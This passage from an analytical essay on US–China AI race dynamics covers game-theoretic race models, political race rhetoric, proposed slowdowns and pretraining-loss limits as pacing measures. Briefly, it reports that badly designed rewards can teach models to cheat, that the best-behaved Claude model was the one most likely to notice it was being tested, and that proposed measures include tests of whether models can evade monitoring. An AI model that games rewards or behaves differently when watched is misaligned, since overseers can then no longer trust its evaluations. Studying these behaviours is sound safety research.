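Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind doesn't know whether cutting corners would win the race or only endanger a win it already had. But developers and governments know something about their own programmes, so only the last two columns bear on published statistics. In those columns, more information can raise or lower the danger. Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know, but this overstates their results. They later note that full information can be safer than partial information when enmity and the range of capability are both low.

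Which teams take risks depends on whether they know each other's capability. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, so a reckless winner emerges only when both teams are weak. When the teams know each other's capability, the leader cuts corners if the follower is close, however strong they both are. As the range of capability widens, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close.

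Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption. They let luck play a part, and measured how small a part with a number $m$ that they call decisiveness. If two states' scores differ by $k$, the one in front wins with probability

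$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-mk}},$$

where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms and not enmity. At $m=6$, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins 65 percent of the time and a state that is 0.3 ahead wins 86 percent of the time. As $m$ grows without limit, the result approaches the earlier model, in which any lead wins for certain.

When luck helps decide the race, sacrificing safety raises a state's chance of winning by less, so states sacrifice less of it. Luck reduces risk most when states know each other's capabilities. In one example with high enmity (0.9), full information is more dangerous than partial information when $m$ is above 6 and safer when it is below. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that publishing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in races where a tiny lead is decisive.

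The two papers therefore differ over information mainly because they make different assumptions about luck. People who argue about AI also disagree on this point, though not in terms of $m$. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes, thinks a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. If he is right, an accurate and widely known estimate of a narrow gap is dangerous. Arbel and Tokson think rivals copy advances too fast for short leads to matter, in which case publishing the gap should do more good than harm.

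Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the missile gap, which they treat as a race with private information and a large difference in capability. Nikita Khrushchev boasted of Soviet missile production, and American officials couldn't check his claims. But in the model, a state that can't see its rival still has realistic expectations about it on average. The US Air Force did not, so the case illustrates the effects of false information more than those of missing information. Sputnik is a better example of a true signal that speeds up a race. After the Soviet Union launched it in full view in October 1957, Dwight Eisenhower gave the delayed American satellite programme priority again, and an American launch failed that December.

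A large lead isn't always reassuring either. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If enmity is moderate, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower holds back unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing an earlier version of that work, report that a wider gap makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high. An American official who announced a very large lead might therefore prompt a hostile rival to take more risks.

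### Race claims against safety rules

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, proponents warned that America would lose the AI arms race to China without it. The moratorium did not become law.

Arbel and Tokson collected some of the arguments for the moratorium. The leader of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China". A lobbyist said that a patchwork of state laws would "only slow us down". Advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. On the wider question of a pause for safety, Vice President JD Vance feared that Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." None of these statements contains a figure, so a better estimate of the gap would not have contradicted any of them.

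The lobbyist's claim does depend on a quantity, but it is a different one. If a safety rule delays developers by some number of weeks, the remaining lead is

$$\text{lead after the rule} = \text{lead before} - \text{delay caused by the rule}.$$

If a country's lead is seven months, a law that delays its developers by two weeks uses up little of that lead, but a law that delays them by six months uses up most of it. Participants in the debate have put far more effort into estimating the lead than the delay. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, does discuss the delay, and argues that well-designed rules often help companies by making their obligations clear. Its main comparison is with environmental standards for cars, which lends the argument some support but is little help in estimating how many weeks an AI developer would lose to a testing requirement.

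Abiri also cites the gap between the countries' models, but to argue against haste. He takes its fall from nine to two percent in thirteen months as proof that no lead lasts, and concludes that America would be giving up safety for nothing. The percentages appear to be ratios of Arena scores, like the meaningless 2.7 percent of 2026, but his argument depends only on the gap having shrunk. Someone who wanted to deregulate could cite the same fall as a reason to hurry.

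The argument returned in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the development of the most capable models. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with Donald Trump's declaration that whoever wins AI, wins. Trump also said that America was ahead of China and would stay ahead. He was probably right that America was ahead, but this belief did not make him more willing to slow down.

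It is harder to tell whether such claims change what the public wants. A clean test would show a claim about China to a randomly chosen half of the respondents, then ask everyone about regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead reports an experiment in which people in seven countries rated alternative designs for regulating AI. Support was wide, with even the less popular designs scoring above 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. People who saw AI as a high risk and people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation. But respondents were judging forms of regulation, not weighing regulation against a Chinese lead, so the survey can't show how much of that support would remain after people saw an advertisement about China.

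The effect of better numbers on developers is also uncertain. Arbel and Tokson argue that policy based on a race can put real pressure on laboratories, or give a "convenient alibi" to those that neglect safety anyway. Evidence that China is far behind might relieve the pressure, but a company that wanted an excuse could find another.

### What a lead can pay for

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned about the rhetoric of an AI race in 2018. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, arguing that the story of two superpowers racing for decisive AI is largely a fiction, and that governments that act on it may bring about the race they fear. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a passage in which he does accept that AI may at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely. The strong version of the story also assumes that AI can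 speed up AI research, and he sets out these assumptions so that readers can judge each one.

Arbel and Tokson describe how the fiction could become true. One country invests defensively, its rival sees this as a threat and responds, and each then treats the other's spending as proof that the race was real. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and America should avoid provoking it. They add that, because AI is so hard to count, two governments may each conclude they would win a confrontation. Better measurement could reduce that danger.

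Better numbers can't settle whether China is racing. The lag between two countries' models shows how far apart the models are, not what the countries' leaders intend. A Chinese company that wants to sell more software may reach a given level of capability as fast as one that is following orders to overtake America. If American officials treat every narrowing of the gap as evidence of a state-led sprint, more precise measurements will give them more occasions to do so.

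The opposing argument is that a lead gives a country time for caution. It follows from the formula $D/e$, in which a larger lead allows more safety. Aschenbrenner wanted America to offer China a deal on safety once it was clear America would win. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thought companies could gain that time through coordination "without sacrificing" America's lead.

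Chinese models have trailed American ones by a measured average of seven months, which is too little time for all of that. If American developers took a year longer than planned and Chinese developers kept to their own schedule, the lead would disappear. Amodei's plan therefore works only if China slows down too, either by agreement (his third step is global coordination) or because something holds it back. Arbel and Tokson's account of how knowledge spreads suggests one thing that might. If Chinese laboratories advance partly by copying what American ones release, slower American progress would slow them too, though nobody knows by how much.

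The choice of measure matters a great deal for shorter delays. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Six weeks is about a sixth of the eight-month lag that CAISI measured for DeepSeek's model, but roughly the whole lag that the Artificial Analysis index gave for Kimi K3. Someone deciding whether America could delay that long and keep its lead would reach opposite answers from these two numbers, so better measurement could improve this decision.

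A better number would also have to measure the right lead. In the race model, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the team in second place, and Anthropic's closest rival is OpenAI, another American company. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index, its best released model scored 179.4 in November and OpenAI's scored 176.4. Anthropic tested its own models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones, so the true difference may be smaller. Chinese models were much further behind on Epoch's index. A large national lead does little to ease the pressure on a company whose nearest competitor is three points away and in the same country. The national lead becomes useful if American companies can agree on a common pace, because the nearest competitor outside the agreement would then be Chinese.

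Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead is in and how a small advantage in a model turns into military dominance. Amodei's case for a lead is weakest on these questions. The lag in months measures benchmark performance. It can show how much time a delay would use up, but not what America would lose if China drew level.

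### Measuring models in order to slow them

The race model also explains why competitors might accept a common limit. With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader can expect a payoff of 0.6 and the follower 0.3. Both would do better if they kept complete safety, which would give the leader 1 and the follower 0.5. But the follower could then cheat by secretly reducing its safety to just under 0.7, which would win it the race and an expected payoff of almost 0.7. The agreement is therefore worth having only if each side can check on the other.

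On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing such limits on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text in the first stage of its training. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gave that company's losses and three objections to relying on the measure.

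One objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, when developers reward it for solving problems. The figures below, from 机器之心's account of the paper, show how much a model can learn at that stage. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
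| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a considerably stronger model. Kaplan's employer competes with OpenAI, but the loss figures are OpenAI's own, and three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern. All three had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan also expects developers to distort the measure once it limits them. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse and still sell an equally good product. To look worse on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make a similar point in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, joking that it is surely possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter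 Z. They support a limit on loss as one part of a wider scheme, but prefer other proposals. They also list comparison between laboratories among the difficulties Pachocki acknowledged. Anthropic's losses run from 0.313 down to 0.225, far below OpenAI's, but this can't mean that Claude 1 was better than o3. The two companies test on different text, so their losses are on different scales, and a Chinese laboratory's would be on a third.

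The last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on rewards later in training, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Kaplan reports that among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in automated tests, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 to 2.67. He calls this evidence preliminary. A good reason for caution is that the best-behaved model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

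Kaplan considers loss a much better indicator of capability than training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, though loss may be a poor limit. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and many used far fewer. Better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding $10^{26}$ operations in a single run, even though computing power is perhaps still the most important resource for AI research as a whole. Companies also need it for experiments and for generating training data.

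This matters for safety law because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations to decide which models count as frontier models. Relying on that number would miss some of the models the laws were written for. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of $10^{25}$, which would bring more of its own models under the rules. A lower threshold would help for a while, but as algorithms improve further, it would eventually miss such models too.

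It also weakens the idea that America's advantage in computing power keeps Chinese developers from training such models. DeepSeek trained V3 with about $3.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations in 2.8 million chip-hours. At the same efficiency, a run of $10^{26}$ operations would take

$$2.8 \text{ million} \times \frac{10^{26}}{3.4 \times 10^{24}} \approx 82 \text{ million chip-hours}.$$

Huawei's Horinger campus, with the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, could supply that in about six weeks, or somewhat longer because the software for Huawei's chips is weaker. So even a site that is small by American standards seems large enough for a training run of the size that produced most of 2026's Claude models. China would still lack Anthropic's algorithms and the computing power for the experiments behind them.

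Governments that want to verify an international agreement face the same difficulty. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for proposals that depend on monitoring large data centres, since smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Another user replied that the statement covers most Claude models, not all, so the strongest may have used more. That correction is fair, but if algorithms keep improving, it only means the problem will come later.

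Kaplan instead proposes combining several measures: loss as an early warning, capability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and the share of AI research that AI performs. Some of these are also difficult to measure, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. These figures describe what happens inside a laboratory, which rankings of countries leave out.

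Public rankings also leave out the strongest models. Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 186.3 in November, 6.9 points above its best released one. Epoch AI measured the frontier advancing 14 points a year, so that gap is about six months of progress, nearly as long as the average lag between American and Chinese models. The conversion is rough because the two indexes aren't identical. A government that planned a slowdown from public scores could badly misjudge how much time it had.

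Publishing everything would bring back the danger in the race model, because rivals would learn both how close they were and how to catch up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

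Readers can't check such a conclusion, but evaluators with access to a laboratory can verify its precautions without telling competitors how capable its models are. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting evaluators on these terms, with access similar to an employee's. These checks would support an agreement to slow down better than another estimate of who is ahead. In the race model, the follower breaks the agreement by cutting back on safety, and the size of the lead doesn't reveal whether it has done so.
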